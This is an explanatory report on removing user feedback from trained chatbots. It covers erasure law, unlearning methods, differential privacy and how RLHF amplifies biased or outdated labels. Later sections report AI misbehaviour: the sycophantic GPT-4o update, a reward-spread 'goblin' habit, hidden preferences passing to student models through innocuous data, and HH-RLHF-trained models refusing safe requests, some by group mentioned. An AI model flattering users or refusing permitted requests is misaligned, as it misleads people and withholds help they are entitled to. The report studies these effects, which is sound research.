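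To judge whether the policy is anonymous, the developer would need to know how it had used the chat. The case for anonymity is strongest if the developer used the chat only to train the reward model, weaker if the user's message also served as a prompt in reinforcement learning, and weakest if the developer used the chat for DPO. A developer that pooled all its feedback without recording these uses would struggle to prove anything about a particular user.

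If thousands of thumbs-downs made the policy less likely to refuse medical questions, that tendency is not information about any one of the people who clicked. HmbBfDI's and the EDPB's readings don't cover such changes in behaviour, and neither does California's law. Someone who wants their views, as well as their words, removed from a model has no obvious right to demand it.

Whether the right to erasure reaches a successor model depends on what the policy wrote. A general explanation of how ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure tablets contains nothing about the user, so a model trained on it gains no personal data about the user from it. But if the developer ran rejection sampling on the user's own message, it must delete that copy of the message too under either European reading. Under the EDPB's reading, it must also assess whether the successor contains personal data.

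If the original training was unlawful but the outputs contained no personal data, the EDPB's reasoning would let the developer keep the successor even if a regulator ordered it to erase the policy. A developer could therefore keep most of the benefit of the unlawful data by training a successor before the order arrived. Defenders of the European approach can reply that the GDPR protects people from the misuse of information about them, that a model without such information does them no harm of that kind, and that fines can deal with the developer's profit.

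The FTC meant its orders to take the profit away directly. The Everalbum order covered models the company had developed even partly with users' data, but the FTC issued it before developers routinely trained chatbots on the outputs of earlier ones. Lawyers could argue either way about whether such an order covers a successor model that was not trained on the original photos or chats. To comply with an order that covered successors, a developer would need to know which model generated each batch of its derived data.

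## Whether the influence of feedback can be removed after training

To remove someone's feedback from a trained model, a developer first needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. The strictest standard is exact unlearning. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, define it for a dataset D and a record z that the developer has to remove:

U(D, train(D), z) has the same distribution as train(D without z).

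Here train is the training procedure and U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the data, the finished model and the record. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. After exact unlearning, every possible model is as likely as if the developer had never trained on the record. Approximate unlearning only aims to come close to this.

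### Two labels out of ten

Suppose raters compared two responses to the ibuprofen question ten times. Response A, which explains the interaction, won seven times, and response B, which refers the user to a doctor, won three times. The reward gap that best fits these labels is the logarithm of the odds, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response and β = 0.5, the odds of A under the best policy are

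exp(ln(7/3)/0.5) = (7/3)² ≈ 5.4,

so the policy chooses A 84.5% of the time.

A rater who chose A in two comparisons now withdraws, leaving A with five wins in the remaining eight. The reward gap should therefore be ln(5/3), or about 0.51, and the odds should be (5/3)² ≈ 2.8. Exact unlearning has to lower A's share to 73.5%.

If the developer corrects only the reward model, A's share stays at 84.5%, because a finished policy no longer uses the reward model. The developer has to change the policy as well. A DPO policy has the same target.

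A dataset this small exaggerates the effect. If A had won 7,000 of 10,000 comparisons, withdrawing two of those wins would lower its share of wins by less than 0.01 percentage points. A withdrawal matters more if the model can reproduce the person's text, or if many people withdraw together.

### Retraining without the data

Retraining a model on only the remaining data removes the influence of the deleted data exactly, by definition. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this is often too expensive for today's largest models. Feedback is a relatively easy case because it usually enters training after the model has learned from general text. A developer that saved a copy of the model from before the feedback was used can restart from that copy and repeat only the later stages. It can also collect deletion requests and handle them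 in one run.

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which takes less computation than retraining from scratch but requires the developer to plan for deletions before training. The developer divides the data into shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. In use, the system combines the responses of all the models. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved before that record's slice was added and retrains only that shard's model from there.

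With 20 equal shards, and training time proportional to the amount of data, a single deletion costs at most a twentieth of full retraining. The saving shrinks when requests hit several shards at once, a weakness that *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out. If k requests fall on the shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

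20 × (1 − 0.95^k).

Twenty requests would affect about 13 shards, and 60 would affect about 19. A developer should also keep all of one person's records in the same shard, because otherwise a single request could affect every model.

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls the resulting system an ensemble of weak learners. These learners would be weakest on rare subjects, since each shard would get only five of a hundred pairs about drug interactions.

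SISA suits reward models fairly well, because a developer can average the scores of 20 small models. It is a poor fit for policies, because running 20 language models for every reply would take a lot of computing power, and a single policy trained against the averaged score depends on every shard. After a deletion, the developer of such a policy can correct the reward with little computation but still has to retrain the whole policy. Bogen and colleagues add that nobody can apply such methods to a model that has already been trained another way.

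### Exact unlearning in reinforcement learning

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a system learning from a stream of users can avoid most retraining. They make the learner stable, so replacing one user changes the probability of any outcome by at most a small number ρ.

Their algorithm keeps running totals of what happened with each user and adds random noise to them before updating the policy. When a user withdraws, the developer replaces that user's contribution with a dummy one, then runs a random test on each noisy total that included the user to decide whether to keep it. If every total passes, the developer keeps the existing policies. If one fails, the developer corrects it and retrains from that point. The test's probabilities are set so that the resulting policies have exactly the same distribution as if they had been trained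 on the corrected data from the start.

After T users, the probability of having to retrain is

ρ√(2 log₂ T).

With ρ = 0.01 and a million users, about 6% of deletions need more than some bookkeeping. A smaller ρ lowers this share but makes learning worse, because it requires more noise. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's upper bound on the reward lost during learning includes a term proportional to S²A/ρ, where S is the number of states the system can be in and A is the number of actions. They also prove that any algorithm this stable has a loss that grows with 1/ρ.

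The theory doesn't yet cover chatbots, because it assumes there are few enough states to keep a count for each. A chatbot's state is the conversation so far, and with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^500 conversations of 100 tokens. The learner must also store statistics about every user in case they withdraw, which is awkward for a developer that wants to delete old records on a schedule. When retraining is necessary, the algorithm needs data on how later users would have reacted to different policies. A simulation can provide that, but a developer can't collect reactions from the chatbot users of 2024 to replies they never saw.

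### Training in reverse

The approximate methods start from the finished model and change it. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the dataset, and gradient ascent lowers it for the text to be removed, by minimising

average of log π(y),

where y is a response in that set and π(y) is its probability under the model.

This loss has no lowest value, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent improved forgetting only briefly before the model collapsed and wrote gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each unwanted response as the loser of a DPO pair that has no winner. The loss is

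(2/β) × average of log(1 + (π(y)/π₀(y))^β),

where π₀ is now the model before unlearning. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2u^β/(1 + u^β), with u = π(y)/π₀(y).

This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.18 by the time the response is a hundredth as likely as before, so training on that response slows down, whereas gradient ascent would continue at full strength.

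Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Earlier methods had trouble removing even a tenth of the data without ruining the model, but methods based on NPO gave reasonable results when the team removed half. To protect the rest of the model, these methods usually add a second loss that rewards good performance on the data to be kept.

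### Unlearning a label

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of a single text, but a preference label records a choice between two. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, argue that developers can't make a policy unlearn such a choice directly, because a policy generates single responses. This claim seems too strong for DPO, where the implied reward gives every choice a probability. For ordinary RLHF, the paper proposes changing the reward model first and then the policy.

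The method begins with a bad response and looks for the preference pairs that led to it, using the reward model's internal representation of the texts. The team then trains the reward model in reverse on those pairs. If L is the average log-probability of their labels, each step changes the reward model's weights θ to

θ − α∇L,

where α is the size of the step. Finally, the team trains the existing policy to maximise

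average new reward on the prompts with bad responses − β × distance from the old policy on the other prompts.

GPT-4 judged the results against those of a model trained only by imitation. For dialogue, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO won 68.0% of these comparisons before the procedure and 78.5% afterwards. Across all models and tasks, the win rate rose by 4 to 13 percentage points.

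The team wanted better responses, and these win rates don't show that the method removes a withdrawn label accurately. In the ten-label example, the correct share for A is 73.5%, whether or not that makes the policy better. Reverse training on the two withdrawn wins lowers the reward gap from 0.85, but nothing makes it stop at 0.51. Each step is proportional to the probability that the reward model gives to B, which is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 when the gap reaches zero, and higher after that. If the developer continues too long, the reward model will favour B.

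The policy stage is also imprecise because its penalty doesn't apply to the prompts being corrected. Without the penalty, the optimal policy for those prompts always gives whichever response scores higher, so A's share would be 100% or 0%.

A more accurate correction would be to retrain the reward model without the two labels, then train the old policy on the new reward minus the old one. For A against B, that difference is ln(5/3) − ln(7/3), or about −0.34. With the usual penalty and β = 0.5, this training would ideally multiply the old odds of 5.4 by (5/7)², giving the correct value of 2.8. Real training only approaches the ideal policy, so the correction would still be approximate, but its target would be right and only the reward model would need full retraining.

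Making a model unlearn bad examples doesn't reliably improve it. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, had a Llama 2 model unlearn 150 different groups of 32 undesirable responses. Unlearning some groups made the model match people's preferences better, while unlearning others made it worse. A developer that has a model unlearn everything written under an old rule therefore can't assume that the model will follow the new rule better.

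### Suppressed text can return

Approximate methods may only stop a model from writing something that its weights still contain. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this kind of suppression directly. Their method rewards a small language model for replies that avoid a list of forbidden terms, such as the titles of Stephen King's novels. One version gives a reward of 1 for avoiding them all and 0 otherwise, and another gives partial credit:

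reward = exp(−n/τ),

where n counts the forbidden terms in the reply and τ controls how quickly the reward falls.

Partial credit made training up to three times faster. But on fill-in-the-blank questions about 20 targets, the model's score fell only from 0.66 to 0.38. Its score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 0.60 to 0.47. The method also requires a list of what the model must not mention. For the ibuprofen user, that list might contain their town, job and tablets, so the developer would have to keep a short description of the person who asked to be forgotten.

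Further training can undo suppression even if the new data doesn't contain the suppressed text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, using gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. They then trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions and checked whether it could again give the ten authors' full names. One set covered other facts about the same authors, and the other covered the full names of different authors, using the same wording as the test.

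Training on questions with the same wording consistently restored more of the names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions with the same wording restored names within a few updates, while those about the same authors restored none. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but training on the questions with the same wording restored them completely. Rewriting the unwanted text in many different forms before unlearning made the unlearning harder to reverse.

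Such a return is possible when a developer starts each model from the previous one. For example, a developer might suppress the ibuprofen conversation and then train the successor on thousands of new conversations in which people list their tablets and ask about a painkiller. None of these mentions the original user, but their wording is similar to the original conversation's.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares a model that has unlearned some text with one retrained without it, after giving both the same further training. The retrained model has nothing to recover because it never trained on the text. This makes the comparison a better test than checking the unlearned model once, since it separates suppressed text from text that any model could learn or guess. It requires a retrained model, but a developer could use a smaller version of its model.

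*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) instead trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. In these experiments, the new model trained for as many steps as the original, so the extra protection required about as much training as retraining from scratch.

### Tests that disagree

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark. The table shows some of the results, and higher scores are better overall. The forgetting score is higher when the model shows less knowledge of the removed data, and the privacy score comes from membership tests.

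| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO (a later version of NPO) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent plus training on the kept data) | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

NPO and GradDiff removed more than retraining did, which damaged privacy. A retrained model can still get some answers right without the deleted data, so a model that does unusually badly on one person's conversation reveals that the developer tried to remove that conversation. Dorna and colleagues also found that different ways of combining the scores can produce very different rankings.

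The tests vary in quality. Dorna and colleagues tried 12 of them on 60 models, half of which had trained on the relevant facts. They also checked whether each test still gave sensible results on unlearned models after they compressed the weights or trained the models on the removed data again. Most membership tests distinguished the two halves very well, with AUROCs above 0.9, but compression could reverse their results. The best test overall was extraction strength, which measures how easily someone can get the model to complete the removed text. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) reports similar differences among 13 tests for models that also process images.

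A single successful test is weak evidence that a developer has removed the influence of feedback from a model. The developer should at least run several tests and repeat them after compressing the model and training it further, since it may well do both before release.

### People don't ask for deletion at random

Researchers often evaluate unlearning by removing randomly chosen records. Cianfarani and Cohen object that real deletion requests depend on who people are, what they have seen the model do and who they talk to.

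In the ten-label example, suppose four people who each chose A once agree to withdraw their labels. Each response then has three wins, and A's share under the best policy falls from 84.5% to 50%. If four labels are deleted at random, the expected proportion of wins for A stays at 70%. Exact unlearning would carry out either change. An organised group could therefore use deletion requests to change a chatbot's behaviour, and the developer might have to collect new labels to restore the balance.

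Cianfarani and Cohen tested this on image classifiers. They chose which records to delete by estimating how much each contributed to the model's accuracy, and these deletions did clearly more damage than random ones. Few real groups could choose so well, because they would need to know a lot about the rest of the data.

People may also wait to see how the model responds to other requests. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine Bob, who tries a model before release and finds that it doesn't reveal his personal information, so he doesn't request deletion. The developer then removes other people's data, and the final model outputs Bob's. This is plausible because, in earlier research they cite, removing the records most exposed to membership tests left other records more exposed.

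Such delayed requests also break SISA's guarantee, which assumes that requests are independent of how the data was randomly divided into shards. A released model depends partly on that division, so requests made in reaction to the model do too.

### What unlearning can't do for the law

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that unlearning can't by itself achieve what lawmakers want. Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, so it wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires removal. Removal, however, doesn't control what the model writes.

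Even a perfectly retrained model could reveal something about the ibuprofen user. If someone entered the user's age, weight and job and asked which conditions such a person might have, the model could correctly suggest high blood pressure from what it had learned about other people. A model can also produce someone's phone number even if the number was not in its training data, because it has learned the format of phone numbers.

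The developer also has to decide what to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete one person's photos should cover family pictures, or pictures with that person in the background. Similarly, a developer might have to decide whether a request to delete feedback should cover a contractor's corrected reply, or another user's chat about the same person. Removing more of this material leaves less of the person's information behind, but also discards more of what other people wanted to contribute.

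These arguments are convincing against the claim that unlearning will make a model safe for privacy, but weaker against more modest claims. If someone objects that a company used their conversation without consent, exact removal gives them what they asked for, even though the model may still be able to guess their condition. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may be enough in such cases. For suppression, they expect regulators to ask whether the company made a reasonable effort, a standard that an imperfect method could meet.

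A developer retiring an old norm wants to remove a behaviour, not just the influence of particular data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls removing a behaviour "unlearning" and removing the influence of particular data, such as mislabelled or outdated examples, "untraining". If a developer untrains 10,000 outdated labels that favoured refusals, the refusals could continue if other labels also taught the model that habit. New training against the habit would be a better remedy, and it doesn't require finding every example that caused it.

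### Leaving the data out of the next model

Developers usually delete the stored feedback, leave finished models unchanged and keep the data out of the next training run. Whether this eventually removes the data's influence depends on what the next model takes from the old one. The table continues the ten-label example, with β = 0.5 and the best policy in each case. The last column shows what A's share would have been if the withdrawn labels had never existed.

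| What the next model takes from the old one | A's share | Without the two labels from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| The reward model | 84.5% | 73.5% |
| The policy's responses, which it imitates | 84.5% | 73.5% |
| The policy's weights, followed by training on the eight remaining labels | 93.8% | 88.5% |

Only the first row describes exact removal with a delay. In the other rows, the withdrawn labels still affect the new model, even though the developer can truthfully say that it didn't train the model on them. These rows probably describe most developers, since they commonly build on earlier chat models or train on selected responses from them.

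Inherited responses are the hardest to check for. *Position* (2026) discusses a model that improves at mathematics by training on another model's reasoning without permission. Even if the developer later stops it from reproducing those texts, it may keep the improved ability. Similarly, even if no test recovers the ibuprofen user's words from a successor model, that user's label could still have helped shape how the model answers medical questions.

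To be in the first row, a developer could keep a copy of its model from before any feedback and build each generation from that copy. It would retrain the reward model on the remaining labels and regenerate all derived data. It could keep the prompts and human-written examples that nobody had asked it to delete. This would cost more than continuing from the last model, but less than repeating the training on general text. To limit the cost, the developer could do this once a year and continue from the last model for the releases in between.

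The delay can still be long. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and keeps each one available for two years. If a user withdraws just after a release, the next model, six months later, can exclude their data, but the old one will stay in use for another eighteen months. Nobody can recall a model once the developer has published its weights.

### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy limits how much any record can affect a model before anyone asks for its removal. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible outcome of training,

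P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it),

and the same with the two sides exchanged. With ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. Many methods also allow a small probability δ that the limit fails.

A developer can protect labels by changing some of them at random before training. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the standard method, which keeps the true label with probability

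e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

and otherwise reverses it. With ε = 1, about 73% of labels survive unchanged. If A really won 70% of comparisons, it would appear to win about 59%, and the developer could work back to 70% because it knows the reversal rate. The random reversals alone would add a standard error of about 30 percentage points to an estimate from ten labels, but only about 1 point with 10,000.

This protects a contractor well against someone discovering which response they preferred, but it does little to protect the ibuprofen user, whose medical details are in the conversation, not the label.

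For RLHF, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies differential privacy only to the reward model. Any policy derived from that reward model has the same guarantee, as long as the data doesn't affect the policy in any other way. A developer that also uses the stored conversations as prompts would break that condition. For DPO, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary training under a strict privacy limit, which suggests that the loss in quality can be small.

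That guarantee covers a single record, but one person may have contributed many. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) raises the same concern about earlier methods. Under the basic definition, the limit for k records is e^(kε). If ε is 0.1 per comparison, the limit for a rater with 67 comparisons, the median in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, would be e^6.7, or about 800, which is too high to offer much protection. Protecting all of a person's records requires more noise or a cap on how many labels each person contributes.

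Differential privacy leaves the data with a small influence on the model, so it isn't exact unlearning, and someone who never wanted the company to use their data may still object. But it avoids some of the problems with later removal, because the developer doesn't have to find the record or judge when to stop reverse training. Researchers have also used differential privacy to extend unlearning guarantees to people who wait before making a request.

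It also limits the influence of unusual raters most, since each of them affects a reward model more than other raters do. It does little to remove an outdated norm that thousands of raters shared.

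## How outdated and contested labels shape later models

Unless a developer removes outdated and contested labels, its next model learns from them. That model is often more one-sided than the raters were, because training against a reward can make it almost always favor what only a modest majority of them preferred.

### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a careful answer about ibuprofen to a referral to a doctor. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that fits this split is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the careful answer by

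exp(ln 1.5/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58.

If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the new model gives the careful answer 98% of the time.

This assumes that only two responses are possible, that the reward model fits the 60% exactly, and that training reaches the best policy. The result also depends on how often the starting model wrote the careful answer. If it did so only 1% of the time, the new model would do so 37% of the time.

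Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two responses. If a share p of raters prefers a response y, its probability under the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y) × p^(1/β).

The table applies this rule to several values of β, again with equal starting odds.

| β | Share of answers if 60% of raters prefer it | Share of answers if 80% prefer it |
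|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9999% |

With equal starting odds, a larger β brings the model's answers closer to an even split. At β = 1, the answers split in the same proportions as the raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 even a 51% majority would get 98% of the answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, a 51% majority would get every answer.

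Amplification is useful when the minority labels are mistakes. If 40% of the raters were careless, a model that follows the other 60% almost all the time is better than one that copies their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues make this point about a public Anthropic dataset on which raters disagreed 37% of the time, much of it probably at random. But if the 40% had a considered reason to prefer a referral, the model's answers will almost never reflect their view.

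Slocum and colleagues propose a training method with two settings, one for staying close to the starting model (β) and one for variety (α). The probability of a response is then proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the careful answer's share falls from 98% to 88%, and with α = 1 and equal starting odds it would be 60%. They got the best results with intermediate values of α, because writing quality began to decline as α grew.

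The same arithmetic applies to outdated labels. Suppose a developer has 550 old labels that favour the referral and has collected 450 under a new rule that favours the careful answer. With β = 0.1, the model still refers people to a doctor 88% of the time. Another 222 new labels would cut that to 12%. Old labels can therefore delay a change of norm for a long time and then lose their influence quite suddenly. When new labels outnumber them nine to one, they have practically no effect in this ideal case. Old labels matter most on subjects with few new labels.

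Amplification also carries over to a successor that starts from the finished model. If opinion shifts and raters now split evenly between the two responses, the new reward gap is zero, so a second round of training doesn't change the odds. The successor still gives the careful answer 98% of the time, even though raters no longer prefer it overall.

### When raters reward agreement

Some label errors all point the same way, for example when raters favour replies that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a bias makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. If the starting model endorses it with probability q, training changes that probability by

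q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that agree, m₀ is the same average over the replies that don't, and Z is the average over all replies. Endorsement rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the starting model is equally likely to endorse or reject a claim, so biased labels have fairly little effect on a model that is already accurate. If biased labels multiply the odds of agreement by 2.25, a model that endorsed a false claim half the time will endorse it 69% of the time, while one that endorsed it 2% of the time will endorse it only about 4% of the time.

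A reward model can also make a policy more sycophantic even though it scores corrections higher on average, so a developer that checked only the average scores would miss the problem. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and 1% score 3. Agreeing replies then average 0.03. With β = 1 and a starting model that agrees half the time, training lowers agreement to about 30%. With β = 0.2, it raises agreement to 99.5%, because the policy concentrates on the rare replies that score 3.

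Rejection sampling has a similar effect. Shapira and colleagues show that picking the best of N replies depends only on how the replies rank, not on how far apart they score. If replies that agree with the user always score slightly higher than corrections, and the model writes each kind half the time, the best of ten will agree 99.9% of the time. It is a correction only when all ten replies are.

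The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in which user ratings seem to have had this effect. OpenAI had added a reward based on these ratings and also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, but no published test isolates their effect, so how much they contributed is unknown.

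OpenAI's checks before release did little to catch the sycophancy. Its offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same kind of signal used to train it.

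The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to refine its training techniques. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good.

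Restoring the old model completely removed the influence of the new reward, since the old model had never trained on it. This worked because the mistake was days old and a good earlier version existed. A developer that discovers a bias after it has passed through several model generations has either no good earlier version to restore or only a much weaker one. OpenAI still says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

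### How goblins reached GPT-5.5

The goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models are a clearer example of how a habit can pass from one model generation to the next. OpenAI doesn't attribute them to human labels, so they aren't evidence about raters.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the model using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked the team to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

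With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The team compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, the habit spread to responses without those instructions, where mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion.

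OpenAI describes a loop that could then have strengthened the habit. Playful replies earn a higher reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the model writes more replies that do. The company uses some of the model's outputs to fine-tune a model by imitation, and that model becomes more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI's search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found mentions of goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

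OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and even without the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

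This is good evidence that a habit can outlast the feature that produced it, but weaker evidence about how the habit reached GPT-5.5. The model might have picked up the goblin habit from the fine-tuning data, from the faulty reward during its own training, or from both, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two. Training a copy of the model without the goblin examples would have shown how much they contributed.

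Goblins were also unusually easy to find, because anyone can search a dataset for the word. If raters once favoured sending people to a doctor, no single word identifies the resulting replies, and many of them are right to recommend one. A developer would have to judge each referral against its current rules, as it would with the original labels.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Filtering derived data may not be enough even when the developer knows what to look for. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that raised this concern. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student often chose cats when asked about its favourite animal. The experiment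 worked with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that this subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning they start from the same weights. Later tests mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports training Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo teacher, and OLMo students on numbers from a Qwen teacher, to test whether preferences for three animals would transfer. No preference transferred meaningfully in either direction. The largest increase was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%.

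Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to ordinary instructions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model improved from about 27% to 44% at counting letters. A student with a different base model stayed at 9.5%, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on the task. This test is closer than the cat experiment to the situation of a developer with old feedback, because training had put the ability in the teacher's weights.

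How strongly a trait passes from teacher to student also depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. When training could change all of the student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. The figure was 87% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing power because it trains only a very small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree, because other ways of restraining training and adding more data also strengthened the effect. Full training needed far more examples than LoRA did, but large developers have much more data to train on.

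A model with a hidden preference can pass it on without writing anything, by selecting preference pairs from an existing dataset. In one of their tests, the researchers instructed a teacher model to hold a preference and calculated, for each pair, how much the instruction increased the teacher's tendency to favour the winning response over the losing one. They then trained a student with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs. The student acquired the preference, although all the pairs and labels had existed beforehand.

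This matters to a developer that uses an old model to decide which old pairs to keep. Even if every pair passes inspection, the selection could still favour the old model's habits. A larger β, which makes a policy less extreme on a divided vote, strengthened the transfer in these tests, and there was no transfer with a small β.

Because of the condition about base models, the danger arises when a developer releases several updates built on the same pre-trained model, but usually not when it trains a new one from scratch. However, Feng and colleagues saw weak transfer between different base models. They also discuss a related experiment in which a teacher's preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, passed to other models through filtered answers, apparently because the answers still contained subtle traces of it. All of these studies used artificial traits or skills. They show that a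 habit learned from raters could pass through innocent-looking text, but not how often this happens.

### Errors in datasets that many developers reuse

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), with about 160,800 training pairs from 2022, is the most thoroughly checked collection of old feedback. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024 other researchers had cited the associated paper more than 1,000 times and trained more than 200 models on the data.

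For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of two. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had judged less harmful. They considered only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a sensible reply, and 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

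Most of these labels aren't wrong, because the raters had no good reply to choose and chose the less harmful one. But a model trained on the pairs learns to imitate the chosen replies. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models on the helpfulness data alone and, separately, on the full dataset. The table shows how often each version refused.

| Model | Safe requests, helpfulness data only | Safe requests, full dataset | Unsafe requests, full dataset |
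|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its replies, often alongside a statement that it did not understand the question. Refusals also depended on which group a question mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions about African Americans and 30% of those about young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of the data, where many of the prompts are abusive, so the models may have learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of a harmful prompt. When the team removed every conversation whose prompt named a group, refusals of safe requests fell to 23.2% for GPT-2 but rose slightly for Pythia. Both models are old and small. The team chose them because they had no earlier safety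 training that might have hidden the effect.

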